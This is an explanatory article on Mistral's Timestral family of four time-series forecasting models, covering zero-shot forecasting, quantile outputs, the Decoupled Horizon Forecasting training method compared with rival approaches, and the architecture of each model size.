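# Timestral: Mistral's four small forecasting models and how they run without a GPU

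## What Timestral is and how a pretrained forecasting model works

Timestral is a family of four time-series forecasting models that Mistral, a French artificial intelligence company, released on 15 October 2026. A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as the temperature of a pump every 15 minutes or the daily sales of a shop, and a forecasting model estimates the values that come next. The four models have about 5, 28, 123 and 209 million parameters. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterwards, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Large language models have billions of parameters and usually need a graphics processor (GPU), but all four Timestral models run on an ordinary server processor.

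In its launch post, *Introducing Timestral* (2026), Mistral outlined the ideas behind the models and promised a technical report. *Timestral*, by Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026), followed on 28 October with details of the design, training and benchmark results, including first place for the largest model on three public benchmarks. The trained parameters are on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the inference code, which runs the models, is on GitHub. Timestral is therefore open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters, though what they may do with them depends on the licence. Mistral places Timestral in a line of specialised "Forged" models, the next of which predicts how a car deforms in a frontal collision.

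### Forecasting a series without fitting a model to it

The classical way to forecast a series is to fit a model to that series alone. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), probably the best-known example, predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors, usually after replacing each value with its change from the previous one. A factory with 10,000 sensors therefore needs 10,000 sets of weights, and a sensor installed last week has almost no history for estimating its weights.

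Neural networks such as PatchTST, from 2023, learn one set of parameters for all the series in a dataset instead of fitting each series separately, so a pattern common to many sensors can improve the forecast for each. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Amazon's forecasting model of that name, calls methods like ARIMA local and networks like PatchTST global. The word "global" is slightly misleading, because developers still typically train such a network from scratch on each dataset and, as Mistral points out, what it learns in one domain does not carry over to the next.

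A pretrained model, or time-series foundation model, can also forecast series from outside the datasets it was trained on. Its developers train it once on a large and varied collection of series, and users then apply it unchanged to their own. This is called zero-shot forecasting, which Ansari and colleagues define as forecasting a previously unseen dataset with no additional training, adaptation or fine-tuning. Early developers applied existing language models to series of numbers. Later developers mostly borrowed the architecture and trained it on time series instead.

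A pretrained model can forecast series as unrelated as a pump's readings and a supermarket's sales because the same patterns appear in series of every origin, even when the mechanisms behind them differ. These patterns include trends, daily cycles, sudden shifts of level and bursts of noise. A model trained on enough combinations of them can recognize the ones in a new history and extend them. Timestral is a fairly clear example, because Mistral pretrained it entirely on artificial series and used real data only in a second, much shorter stage.

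Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on data from the domain of interest. It lies between training a separate network for each dataset and using a pretrained model zero-shot. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) did this for economics in *MacroCast*. They trained a base model of about 1.2 million parameters entirely on artificial series, then fine-tuned it on FRED-MD, a monthly panel of American economic indicators. The fine-tuned parameters carry information about those indicators, so the model's forecasts of them no longer count as zero-shot. Mistral offers fine-tuning for Timestral through Forge, but the downloadable models work without it.

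A zero-shot model still needs data from the user. Its parameters hold nothing about the particular pump, so everything specific to the pump has to come from the history supplied with the request. *Mistral's Timestral is #1 by 0.003 MASE* (slabb, 2026) reports a developer's small test that included recent Paris weather. The 209M model lost to the rule "repeat yesterday" when it had one summer of history, but beat every baseline by a third when it had three years. The size of the effect will differ elsewhere, but a likely reason for it is general, which is that a single summer contains no yearly cycle for the model to extend.

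Skipping the fitting moves much of the computation to the forecasting. Once someone has fitted an ARIMA model, each new forecast takes a handful of multiplications, while a pretrained model has to process the supplied history through millions of parameters for every forecast. Small models are of interest because they reduce this computation, which may determine whether the method is usable at all for a company that wants fresh forecasts of 100,000 series every 15 minutes.

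### The main rivals

Five other pretrained models, or families of models, recur in comparisons with Timestral:

- TimesFM-3, from Google, has 331 million parameters; Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, announced it six weeks before Timestral.
- Chronos-2, from Amazon, has about 120 million, according to CorteriIntelligence's *TimeTron v2 33M*, the model page of a smaller forecaster that learned from Chronos-2's outputs.
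- Toto 2.0, from the monitoring company Datadog, comes in five sizes from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters.
- t0-gamma has 256 million and belongs to a family that users can run locally with The Forecasting Company's *tfc-t0* software package.
- TiRex-2, from the Austrian company NXAI, has 82.5 million, a figure from The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026).

Whether Timestral counts as small depends on the model and the comparison. Its largest model has fewer parameters than TimesFM-3 or t0-gamma, but more than Chronos-2 and more than twice as many as TiRex-2. The 5M and 28M models are small compared with other developers' models, except Toto 2.0, which has versions with 4 million and 22 million parameters.

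### What goes into a forecast

The context is the observed history that the model receives, and the horizon is the number of future time steps to forecast. Three weeks of pump temperatures might be the context for a horizon of one day. When a plant records several series together, such as a pump's vibration, temperature and pressure, each series is a variate. Timestral can forecast variates jointly, which can help because a rise in one often explains a change in another.

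A covariate is a series given to the model only to inform its forecast of another series. A past-only covariate has values only for the context, while a known-future covariate also has values for the horizon. Jain and Sen illustrate both with a retail chain that sells ice cream. The number of people who walked past the shops is past-only, because nobody has tomorrow's count. The calendar of promotions is known-future, because the chain decides it. Given only the sales history, a model projects the usual weekly pattern through the promotion days. With the calendar as a covariate, TimesFM-3 can relate earlier promotions in the context to the sales on those days, and in the example it raises its forecast by about 20% on each planned promotion day. Similarly, when forecasting for a pump, the model can use the production schedule to account for heat from a scheduled increase in load.

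Ansari and colleagues put the whole task into one expression. With a context of $T$ steps, a horizon of $H$ steps, target values $Y$ and covariates $X$, a probabilistic forecaster estimates

$$P(Y_{T+1:T+H} \mid Y_{1:T},\, X_{1:T+H}),$$

the probability distribution of the future targets given the past targets and the covariates. The index on $X$ runs beyond $T$ to make room for known-future values; for a past-only covariate those entries are missing. Most pretrained models before Chronos-2 could use only the $Y_{1:T}$ part, and one series of it at a time. Google's models had the same limit up to TimesFM-2.5, of September 2025.

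Petralia and colleagues give Timestral neither timestamps nor the sampling frequency, so 15-minute readings and monthly totals both enter the model as plain sequences of numbers. In 15-minute data, the model has to infer the daily cycle from a pattern that repeats every 96 steps. If a public holiday falls within the forecast horizon, the user has to supply it as a known-future covariate, typically a series of zeros with a one on the holiday.

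### Why the forecast is a set of quantiles

For each future step Timestral returns a set of quantiles. The quantile at level $\tau$ is the value $q_\tau$ below which the outcome $y$ should fall with probability $\tau$:

$$P(y \le q_\tau) = \tau.$$

Suppose the forecast of a pump's temperature for two o'clock tomorrow has a 10% quantile of 61°C, a 50% quantile of 64°C and a 90% quantile of 70°C. The 50% quantile is the median, so the reading is equally likely to be above or below it. The reading has a 10% chance of being below 61°C, a 10% chance of being above 70°C and an 80% chance of being between the two. The range extends twice as far above the median as below it, so a reading far from the median is more likely to be above it than below.

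An engineer can use the 90% quantile as an alert threshold. A reading of 72°C at two o'clock would raise an alarm. The same reading during a heavy production run might not, if the model had the production schedule and put the 90% quantile for that hour at 75°C. Even a healthy pump will exceed the threshold one time in ten, which at 96 readings a day means nine or ten false alarms. If that is too many, the engineer can use the 99% quantile instead and expect about one a day.

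Given only the figure 64°C, the engineer would have to guess how far above it is too high. Suppose two pumps both have a median forecast of 64°C and bearings that can be damaged above 75°C, but the first has a 99% quantile of 74°C and the second has a 90% quantile of 78°C. A single-number forecast would be 64°C for both, even though the first has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 75°C at that hour and the second has more than a 10% chance.

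Timestral predicts 21 quantile levels: 1%, every five points from 5% to 95%, and 99%. Chronos-2 also has 21 levels, ranging from 1% to 99%. TimesFM-3 has nine, from 10% to 90%, so a user who wants a 99% alert has to extrapolate. These probabilities are estimates and can be wrong. They also apply to each time step separately. If an engineer draws a line through tomorrow's 96 values of the 90% quantile, the chance that the temperature rises above it at least once during the day is normally well above 10%.

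### One forecast from input to output

Petralia and colleagues use a day-ahead forecast as their representative workload. The context is 2,048 readings of one series at 15-minute intervals, or 21 days and 8 hours of data. The horizon is the next 96 steps, or one day.

The model first cuts the context into patches, which are runs of consecutive time steps. Each patch in Timestral has 32 steps, so here it covers eight hours and the context makes 64 patches. The model then rescales the values so that a series in degrees and a series in millions of euros fall in a similar numerical range. Next, a small network turns each patch into a token, the unit that a transformer (the type of neural network behind Timestral and most language models) handles as a single item. In a language model a token is a word or a piece of one, while in Timestral it is a list of numbers that represents, in this example,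 eight hours of temperatures. The small network also receives 32 markers for missing readings, because the model fills gaps with zeros and could not otherwise distinguish a missing reading from a real zero.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers that use attention, which updates each token with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. The network computes the weights from the tokens' contents. If the series has a daily rhythm, the token for this morning can draw heavily on the tokens for earlier mornings and lightly on the rest. When there are several variates, Timestral also applies attention across them, between tokens at the same patch position.

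Patches greatly reduce the computation in this step. Attention computes a weight for each pair of tokens, so 2,048 readings would require about 4.2 million weights if each reading were its own token. With 64 tokens, it computes only 4,096, about a thousandth as many. The other layers also do less computation, since they run once per token and there are 32 times fewer tokens.

The next day's 96 steps make three more patches. Because their values are not yet known, the model puts a learned placeholder, called a prediction token, at each of the three positions, and these tokens draw on the context through attention. A small final network converts the result at each position into 21 quantiles for each of 32 steps, or 2,016 numbers across the three patches, which the model scales back into degrees. The 50% values form the central forecast for the day, and the other quantiles form the bands around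 it. The model produces all three patches in a single pass, which takes a fraction of a second on a server processor.

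## Forecasting up to 1,024 steps in one pass

A one-day forecast of 15-minute readings fills three patches. The second and third are harder to forecast than the first because the model has no readings for the hours just before them. The distance of a forecast is the number of patches from the end of the context to the target patch, so the next patch is at distance 1 and the last patch of a 1,024-step forecast is at distance 32.

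Timestral learns to forecast at all these distances through a method Petralia and colleagues call Decoupled Horizon Forecasting (DHF). DHF uses separate tokens for the observed history and the forecast positions. Information passes from the history tokens to the forecast tokens but never back. Other models mostly use patch-by-patch autoregression, bidirectional encoders or Contiguous Patch Masking (CPM). The methods differ in how much a model learns from one pass over a training series and in how many passes it needs to make a forecast.

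### Patch-by-patch autoregression

The simplest approach is to train a model to forecast only what comes next and then apply it repeatedly. Google's early TimesFM models worked this way. The first, described in *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2023), used causal attention, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. Because the output at each position uses no future data, it can serve as a forecast. One pass over a 512-step series, cut into 16 patches, trains the model on 16 forecasts: one from 32 steps of history, one from 64, and so on up to 512.

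To forecast further ahead, the model appends its own forecast to the context and runs again. If each run yields one 32-step patch, a 1,024-step forecast takes 32 passes. Das and colleagues' model, TimesFM, takes in 32 steps per token but predicts 128, which cuts this to eight passes. Toto 1.0 predicted 64 steps at a time and needed up to 16 passes, according to *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026). Longer outputs also made TimesFM more accurate at long horizons on average, but they make it harder to train on series shorter than the output, such as yearly totals.

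Each later pass can take less computation than the first, because a causal model can store its intermediate results for the context and process only the new patch. *Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) tests this on the Salesforce model of the same name. With a context of about 10,000 steps, storing the results made a 1,000-step forecast up to 4 times faster and a 10,000-step forecast 17 times faster. The passes still have to run one after another, since each needs the result of the one before. *Speculative decoding*, a technique from language models, reduces the waiting by proposing several patches and checking them all in one pass of the main model. *Accelerating Time Series Foundation Models with Speculative Decoding* (2025) applies it to forecasting.

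A bigger problem is that errors can build up, because an error in the first patch becomes part of the context for the second. The model also predicts several quantiles for each step, but the context has room for only one value per step, so developers usually feed back the median or the mean. Auer, Podest and colleagues (2025), in *TiRex*, the paper on NXAI's first forecasting model of that name, point out that feeding back a single value restarts the probabilistic forecast at every patch, because the next pass treats an uncertain median as a measurement.

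Sampling many possible futures and continuing each one preserves the uncertainty, but it multiplies the computation. In Moirai 2.0, Liu and colleagues compromise by continuing the series from each of the model's nine quantiles, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 candidate values for the next step, and then reducing these to nine quantiles again.

### Bidirectional encoders

Chronos-2 and Falcon-2.0 put prediction tokens after the context, as Timestral does, and forecast the whole horizon in one pass. Their attention is bidirectional, so each token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. This doesn't leak future values when the models are in use, because those values are not in the input.

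Bidirectional attention makes training less efficient. If a training series runs from Monday to Friday, the token for Monday carries information from Friday, so it can't be used to train a forecast made on Monday night. The developers have to cut the series off after Monday and run the model on only that part. A forecast made on Tuesday night needs another run. Each pass over a series therefore trains only one combination of context length and horizon. Ansari and colleagues draw the number of output patches at random for each training batch, so Chronos-2 is trained on many combinations across batches, but it has to encode a context again for each one.

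Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches in their own models. Moirai 1.0 was an encoder that hid about 15% of its tokens and computed its training error on those alone. Moirai 2.0 is causal and computes the error on every token but one. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the causal design and the way Moirai 2.0 carries quantiles forward. Their comparison doesn't settle which approach is better, since Chronos-2 beat Moirai 2.0 on all three benchmarks in Ansari and colleagues' paper.

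### Contiguous Patch Masking

CPM, which Auer and colleagues introduced with TiRex, keeps the efficiency of causal training but also trains the model to forecast at longer distances by hiding stretches of the training series. A hidden patch stays in the sequence as a placeholder without values. After $r$ hidden patches in a row, the model has to forecast a patch at distance $r+1$ from the last visible one. For a real forecast, the software appends the same placeholders to the context, and the model fills them all in one pass.

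For each training series, Auer and colleagues draw a span length of 1 to 5 patches and a probability between 0 and 25%. They cut the series into spans of that length and hide each span with that probability. Neighbouring spans can both be hidden, which makes longer gaps. TiRex is a recurrent network, which processes patches in sequence. When Khwaja and colleagues adapted CPM to a transformer for Toto 2.0, heavier masking did better in their search, with spans of up to 16 patches and probabilities of up to 40%. On average, these settings hide about 12.5% of the patches for TiRex and 20% for Toto 2.0.

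There is good evidence that CPM improves on autoregression. Auer and colleagues trained TiRex in three ways and compared the results on 81 tasks from GIFT-Eval, a public forecasting benchmark. They measured error with CRPS, a score for probabilistic forecasts, and divided it by the error of Seasonal Naive, which repeats the value from one season earlier.

| Training method for TiRex | Long horizons | Short horizons |
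|---|---|---|
| CPM | 0.325 | 0.455 |
| Hidden patches only at the end of each series | 0.335 | 0.475 |
| Next patch only, then autoregression | 0.370 | 0.471 |

Autoregression had a 14% higher error than CPM on long horizons. The two performed equally well on a second benchmark, which had mostly short horizons. Hiding only the final patches gave the worst results of the three methods on short horizons, which suggests that a model benefits from forecasting at many points in each training series.

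CPM has since become the usual choice. *t0* (2026), the paper on t0-gamma's model family, uses it and lists TiRex-2, Toto 2.0 and TimesFM-3 as other adopters. *HART* (2026) uses it for a model that combines attention with a recurrent design. Developers can also combine CPM with bidirectional attention, as *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) does for IBM's PatchTST-FM. *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) follows that recipe, hiding about 40% of each training window. Such a model can fill a gap in the middle using data from both sides, which is interpolation, so the recipe also hides a stretch at the end to include some forecasting in training.

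### How DHF keeps the hidden patches

The drawback of CPM is that hiding a patch to create one long forecast also removes it from the context of every later forecast in that series. Petralia and colleagues illustrate this with seven patches, numbered 0 to 6. The aim is to train forecasts of patch 1 at distance 1, patches 2 and 3 at distances 1 and 2, and patches 4, 5 and 6 at distances 1, 2 and 3.

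With CPM, patch 3 is at distance 2 only if patch 2 is hidden, and patches 5 and 6 are at distances 2 and 3 only if patches 4 and 5 are hidden. Patch 3 is visible again for the last group of forecasts, but patch 2 stays hidden. DHF instead divides the series into the forecast blocks {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} and keeps every observed patch visible for later blocks.

| Patches to forecast | Distances | Context with CPM | Context with DHF |
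|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

One missing patch can matter a good deal in a series this short. Suppose the series holds 15-minute pump temperatures starting at midnight, so each patch covers eight hours. Patch 5 then covers 16:00 to midnight on the second day, and patch 2 covers the same hours on the first. CPM hides patch 2, the only earlier example of the hours the model is forecasting. In a series of several hundred patches, many other days would remain, so one missing patch would probably matter much less.

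DHF keeps patch 2 by giving it two tokens in training. Its context token $\mathbf{v}_2$ holds the observed values, and its prediction token $\mathbf{p}_2$ is the position where the model forecasts them. All prediction tokens start as copies of one learned placeholder and differ only in their position in time. For a block that starts at patch $b$, the attention rules are:

- A context token $\mathbf{v}_i$ draws on $\mathbf{v}_0, \ldots, \mathbf{v}_i$, the context up to and including its own patch.
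- A prediction token $\mathbf{p}_j$ draws on $\mathbf{v}_0, \ldots, \mathbf{v}_{b-1}$, the context before its block, and on $\mathbf{p}_b, \ldots, \mathbf{p}_j$, the prediction tokens of its block up to and including itself.
- A context token never draws on a prediction token.

The output for patch $j$ is therefore a function of exactly these tokens:

$$\mathbf{h}_j = f(\mathbf{v}_0, \ldots, \mathbf{v}_{b-1},\ \mathbf{p}_b, \ldots, \mathbf{p}_j).$$

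For patch 5 in the example, the block starts at 4, so $\mathbf{p}_5$ draws on $\mathbf{v}_0$ to $\mathbf{v}_3$ and on $\mathbf{p}_4$ and $\mathbf{p}_5$. It can use $\mathbf{p}_4$, which holds only what the network has computed about patch 4 so far, but not $\mathbf{v}_4$, which holds readings that would not yet exist when the forecast is made. These rules apply to the series that the model forecasts. Known-future covariates need different rules, because the model is allowed to use their future values.

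DHF is efficient because context tokens ignore prediction tokens. The context's encoding therefore doesn't depend on where the blocks begin and end, so the model can encode the context once and use it for every block. For a series of 257 patches, split into one initial patch and 16 blocks of 16, DHF needs 513 tokens, compared with 2,192 for a bidirectional model, which must encode the context separately for each block.

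Several forecasting networks before Timestral, including MQCNN, used a design called forking-sequences. Mahoney, Oreshkin and Olivares (2025) describe how such a network encodes a series once and forecasts many steps from every possible starting date. DHF does something similar inside a transformer, using prediction tokens that pass through the same layers as the context.

### The claimed advantages and their price

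Petralia and colleagues give three reasons to prefer DHF to CPM. The most important is probably that the developers can choose how often to train each distance without removing any context. A block of $k$ patches contains one forecast at each distance from 1 to $k$. If $K$ is the randomly drawn block length, the average number of forecasts at distance $d$ per block is

$$P(K \ge d).$$

Using more long blocks therefore gives the model more training at long distances. A longer distance can never be more common than a shorter one, however, because every block that reaches distance 10 also passes through distances 1 to 9. With CPM, a forecast at distance 32 requires 31 hidden patches in a row, or 992 missing values. Petralia and colleagues set the maximum block length at 32 patches but do not say how often they use each length.

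For Timestral, they can also imitate missing data more realistically by hiding gaps of varying length at arbitrary time steps, and still use the hidden values as forecast targets. A real sensor may fail at any time, for 20 minutes or five hours, whereas CPM hides whole patches. A developer using CPM could add such gaps, but only in addition to the patches that CPM already hides.

DHF's remaining advantage is that the model can distinguish a gap in the data from a position to forecast. In CPM, a patch that the sensor missed entirely has the same representation as a patch to be forecast. In DHF, the missing patch has a context token with markers for missing values, and the forecast position has a prediction token. This distinction may matter less than it seems, because if a sensor fails for the last eight hours before a forecast, treating those hours as one more patch to forecast is fairly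 sensible.

Hiding context can also help a model. Liu and colleagues hide half of the input patches when they train Moirai 2.0, to make it more robust to missing data. CPM has a similar effect as a by-product, while a developer using DHF has to add it separately.

DHF about doubles the number of tokens in training, since every patch except the first has both a context token and a prediction token. In the seven-patch example there are 13 tokens instead of 7. The computation for attention usually grows with the square of the number of tokens, but here it can be kept to about double, because each prediction token $\mathbf{p}_j$ draws on $j+1$ tokens, as many as the context token at the same position.

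### No direct test against CPM

An ablation, which changes one part of a model and leaves the rest alone, could test whether these advantages improve forecasts, but Petralia and colleagues report none for DHF. Their largest model is more accurate than the CPM models on public benchmarks, but it also differs from them in its training data, its size and much of its architecture, so those results don't show how much of the lead comes from DHF.

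A fair test would train the same network on the same data with each method, using the same amount of computation for both, so the CPM version would process about twice as many training series. Auer and colleagues' three versions of TiRex show that such a comparison is possible and that the training method can matter.

Later studies have tested Timestral only as a complete model. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) tested the 5M and 209M models on 96-hour forecasts of the carbon intensity of electricity in nine Nordic zones. The models' average percentage errors were 6.25% and 6.21%, against 7.56% for seasonal ARIMA. These results are encouraging for Timestral, but 96 hourly values fill only three patches, and the study changes nothing inside the model. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) also tests Timestral-209M, TimesFM-3, t0-gamma and Chronos-2 as complete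 models. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published comparison of DHF and CPM on equal terms, so the case for DHF rests on the argument about lost context.

### What one forecast costs

When a user requests a forecast, Timestral needs only one block, placed after the context. Extending the day-ahead forecast from 96 steps to 1,024 adds 29 prediction tokens to the 67 tokens already in use, and the model still runs once.

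| Method | What one pass over a training series teaches | Passes for 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression with 32-step patches | The next patch, from every position | 32 |
| Bidirectional encoder | Several distances, from one starting point | 1, if within its maximum output |
| CPM | Several distances, from many starting points, with patches missing from the context | 1 |
| DHF | Several distances, from many starting points, with the observed context intact | 1 |

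DHF's single pass is therefore no advantage over CPM, which also forecasts in a single pass. Jain and Sen give this as a reason for adopting CPM in TimesFM-3, after earlier versions had forecast one patch at a time. DHF differs from CPM in its training.

The attention rules prevent each prediction token from drawing on later ones, so tomorrow's forecast is the same whether the user asks for one day or ten, provided there are no known-future covariates. In a bidirectional encoder, tokens for later days can influence tomorrow's forecast.

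Timestral still uses its predicted medians within the single pass, to help set the scale of later patches. The network works with rescaled values, and Timestral converts each forecast patch back using the mean and standard deviation of all values up to the end of the previous patch. Values within the horizon are unknown, so the predicted medians replace them. For the last patch of a 1,024-step forecast from 2,048 readings, the scale depends on the readings and 992 medians. An error in the early medians can therefore shift or stretch the later patches, even though no forecast goes back through the network. Petralia and colleagues use the same statistics in training, which should help the network compensate.

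A more basic objection to forecasting everything at once comes from the developers of Timer-S1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026), a survey, reports that they regard forecasting as a serial problem, in which each step depends on the ones before it, and criticize other one-pass methods for using the same amount of computation on near and distant patches. Timer-S1 adds further layers for each successive patch. Timestral partly addresses this objection, because each prediction token can draw on the ones before it, but all of them pass through the same number of layers.

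Kim, Lee and Song (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-Step Decoding for Time-Series Foundation Models*, tested whether Chronos-2 would do better if it forecast in several passes. They left the model unchanged and split the horizon into blocks in different ways, feeding each block's forecast into the next pass. None of the fixed splits they tried beat a single pass. Choosing a split for each series with knowledge of the true outcome improved the accuracy of single-value forecasts by 3.25% over the fev-bench benchmark, and by 9.13% on its 19 longest-horizon tasks. Their trained selector, which lacked that knowledge, gained only 0.20% and 0.68%. One pass is a sensible default, at least for Chronos-2, although it is not the best choice for every series.

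### Horizons beyond 1,024 steps

The length of a 1,024-step forecast depends on the sampling interval. It covers 42 days of hourly data, more than 10 days at 15-minute intervals, and less than three hours at 10-second intervals.

For longer horizons, Petralia and colleagues suggest forecasting block by block. The model predicts the first 1,024 steps, adds their medians to the context and runs again. A 2,048-step forecast takes two passes instead of the 64 needed for patch-by-patch autoregression, so errors have far fewer chances to build up. But like autoregression, the second pass treats predicted values as measured ones.

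The effect is easiest to calculate for a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus an independent random change. If the changes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the uncertainty after $h$ steps has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{h}.$$

At step 1,024 the standard deviation is $32\sigma$, and at step 1,025 it should be very slightly more. But a forecaster that treats its median for step 1,024 as a real reading forecasts step 1,025 as if it were one step ahead, and so gives a standard deviation of only $\sigma$. Its range from the 10% to the 90% quantile should contain the outcome 80% of the time but would contain it only about 3% of the time. The range widens again during the second block, but at step 2,048 it would still contain the outcome only about 64% of the time. The real model could do even worse, because the median forecast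 of a random walk is a flat line, and after 1,024 steps without movement the model might forecast as if the series had become calmer.

Replacing readings with medians does much less harm to other series. If a pump's temperature follows a fixed daily pattern with independent noise, a forecast for next month is almost as certain as one for tomorrow. Most real series probably lie between these extremes. Slow drifts and sudden changes of level are the main concern, because the second pass receives no information about how uncertain the first one was.

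Auer and colleagues show an example of this on a noisy periodic series from GIFT-Eval. TimesFM 2.0 and Chronos-Bolt feed point estimates back as inputs, and their quantiles move closer together as the horizon grows, while those of TiRex stay apart. Timestral should avoid this problem within its first 1,024 steps, but Petralia and colleagues report no test of its quantiles beyond that point.

The closest evidence on feeding medians back between blocks comes from Toto 2.0, which does the same. Khwaja and colleagues found that its single-pass forecasts generally stayed stable up to about 768 steps on artificial signals. They then used blocks to forecast mixtures of regular waves 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 steps ahead. The 4M model's forecasts became flat or noisy, the 22M model's had deteriorated by 4,096 steps, and the 313M model's kept the pattern up to 4,096 steps but not beyond. Only the two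 models with a billion parameters or more kept the pattern at 8,192 steps, and even the largest lost some of it. All four Timestral models are smaller than 313M. Their design and training differ from Toto's, so they may behave differently, but the result is a reason for caution. The test is also little help in judging uncertainty estimates, because a mixture of regular waves is completely predictable.

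Users could continue the series from several quantiles instead of the median, as Moirai 2.0 does, but a path that follows the 90% quantile for all 1,024 steps of a block is very unlikely for most series. Averaging the data over longer intervals is often simpler. Thirty days of 15-minute readings are 2,880 steps and take three passes, while 30 days of hourly averages are 720 steps and take one. The forecast then covers only hourly averages, so an alert threshold based on its quantiles would not suit individual 15-minute readings.

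## One architecture in four sizes

The four Timestral models are one network built at four sets of dimensions. Each token is a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. The tokens pass through a stack of blocks, which are groups of layers. All blocks have the same layers, except that every fourth one has an extra layer for exchange between series. Petralia and colleagues give these dimensions:

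| Model | Width | Blocks | Heads | Feed-forward width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-5M | 192 | 8 | 3 | 512 | 5.2M |
| Timestral-28M | 384 | 12 | 6 | 1,024 | 27.8M |
| Timestral-123M | 640 | 20 | 10 | 1,712 | 122.6M |
| Timestral-209M | 768 | 24 | 12 | 2,048 | 209.3M |

Nearly everything else is the same across sizes, including the 32-step patches, the 21 quantiles, the order of the layers and the training recipe. An attention layer divides its work among heads, each of which computes its own attention weights from its own 64 numbers, so a wider Timestral model has more heads of the same size. The width of the feed-forward layer, described below, is always about 8/3 of the model's width.

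The smaller models are narrower and deeper than their closest rivals. Timestral-28M has 12 blocks of width 384, while the 22M version of Toto 2.0 has 6 blocks of width 512, according to Khwaja and colleagues. TimesFM-3 is wide for its depth. *Foundation or Formula* (2026), which compares that model with classical methods, reports that it has 20 layers of width 1,280.

### Turning readings into tokens

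The model first rescales the readings. For patch $i$ of a series, it computes the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of all observed values up to the end of that patch, and replaces each value $x$ in the patch with

$$z = \sinh^{-1}\!\left(\frac{x-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

The fraction gives the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The inverse hyperbolic sine leaves small distances almost unchanged and compresses large ones roughly as a logarithm would. If a pump's temperature has a mean of 64°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, a reading of 66°C becomes 0.88 and a reading of 84°C becomes 3.0. A faulty reading of 264°C, 100 standard deviations from the mean, becomes only 5.3, so it still stands out but doesn't swamp the other readings in its patch.

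The mean and standard deviation cover only values up to the current patch, because later values would leak information about the future. If the model rescaled a whole training series with one mean, a temperature jump on Friday would already make Monday's readings look unusually low. The drawback is that the scale drifts. Suppose a series varies around 60 for nine patches, with a standard deviation of 2, and around 80 from then on. In the tenth patch, a value of 80 is 2.8 standard deviations above the running mean. By the eighteenth, the same value is only 1.0 above it, and the network has to learn to adjust for the change. Chronos-2 avoids this drift by using one mean and one standard deviation for the whole context, which it can do because it encodes each context for a single forecast.

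A two-layer network then turns each patch into a token. It takes in 64 numbers, 32 rescaled values and 32 missing-value flags, and returns a vector whose length is the model's width. The model fills gaps with zeros after rescaling, when zero represents the running mean. Without the flags, a failed sensor would look like a pump running steadily at its average temperature.

Known-future covariates get different treatment. Their values are available for the whole window, so the model uses statistics from the whole window. It leaves binary ones, such as a holiday flag, as zeros and ones. Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026), in *TiRex-2*, the paper on NXAI's multivariate model, do the same for binary series and explain why. If a flag is one for a fraction $p$ of the time, standardising it puts its two values

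$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

apart. For a flag that is one on 10% of days, the gap is 3.3, and for one that is one on 1% of days, it is 10. The same holiday would thus look three times as large in a window with few holidays as in a window with many.

It is less clear how Timestral handles categories, such as whether a machine is running, idle or under maintenance. Mistral says in the launch post that the model takes categorical covariates directly, without imposing an order on them, but the network that Petralia and colleagues describe takes only numbers and missing-value flags. A user can get the same effect by supplying one binary series for each state, though this adds variates. Chronos-2 converts each category to a single number. When there is a single target, that number reflects how the target behaved in that category.

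### Inside a block

Each block starts with temporal attention, in which the tokens of one series draw on each other under the rules of DHF. Attention alone takes no account of order, so the model needs some way to represent positions. It uses rotary position embeddings. In each head, a token has a query $q$ and a key $k$, both lists of 64 numbers, and the product of one token's query with another token's key determines the attention weight between them. The model rotates pairs of these numbers by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, the product becomes

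$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)^{\top}(R_{n\theta}\,k) = q^{\top}R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k,$$

where $R$ is a rotation and $\theta$ is the angle per position. Only the distance $n-m$ remains. In 15-minute data three patches make a day, so a head can learn to favour tokens at multiples of three positions back. Timestral rotates only half of the numbers in each head. The other half can match patches by content at any distance, which may help with events that don't recur on a schedule.

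The attention weights in a head add up to one, so a token has to take in something even when no other token is relevant. Timestral deals with this by adding a gate. From the token $x$ that receives the information, the model computes a number between 0 and 1 for each element of the attention output, and multiplies the two:

$$\operatorname{sigmoid}(W_g x)\odot \operatorname{attention}(x).$$

A value near zero discards that element. Chronos-2 (Ansari et al.) handles the same problem with an extra token between the context and the horizon, which can absorb a head's attention when no other token is relevant.

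A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. In the 209M model, it expands the token's 768 numbers into two lists of 2,048, applies a smooth function to one list, multiplies the two lists element by element, and projects the result back to 768 numbers. This design, called SwiGLU, is common in language models.

Every fourth block has an extra attention layer between these two, which works across variates. It connects tokens of different series at the same patch position, so the token for this morning's temperature can draw on the token for this morning's vibration. It can't draw directly on last night's vibration, but temporal attention has already brought that information into this morning's vibration token, so the temperature token can still reflect a delayed effect. The layer has no position embeddings, and listing the series in a different order doesn't change the forecast.

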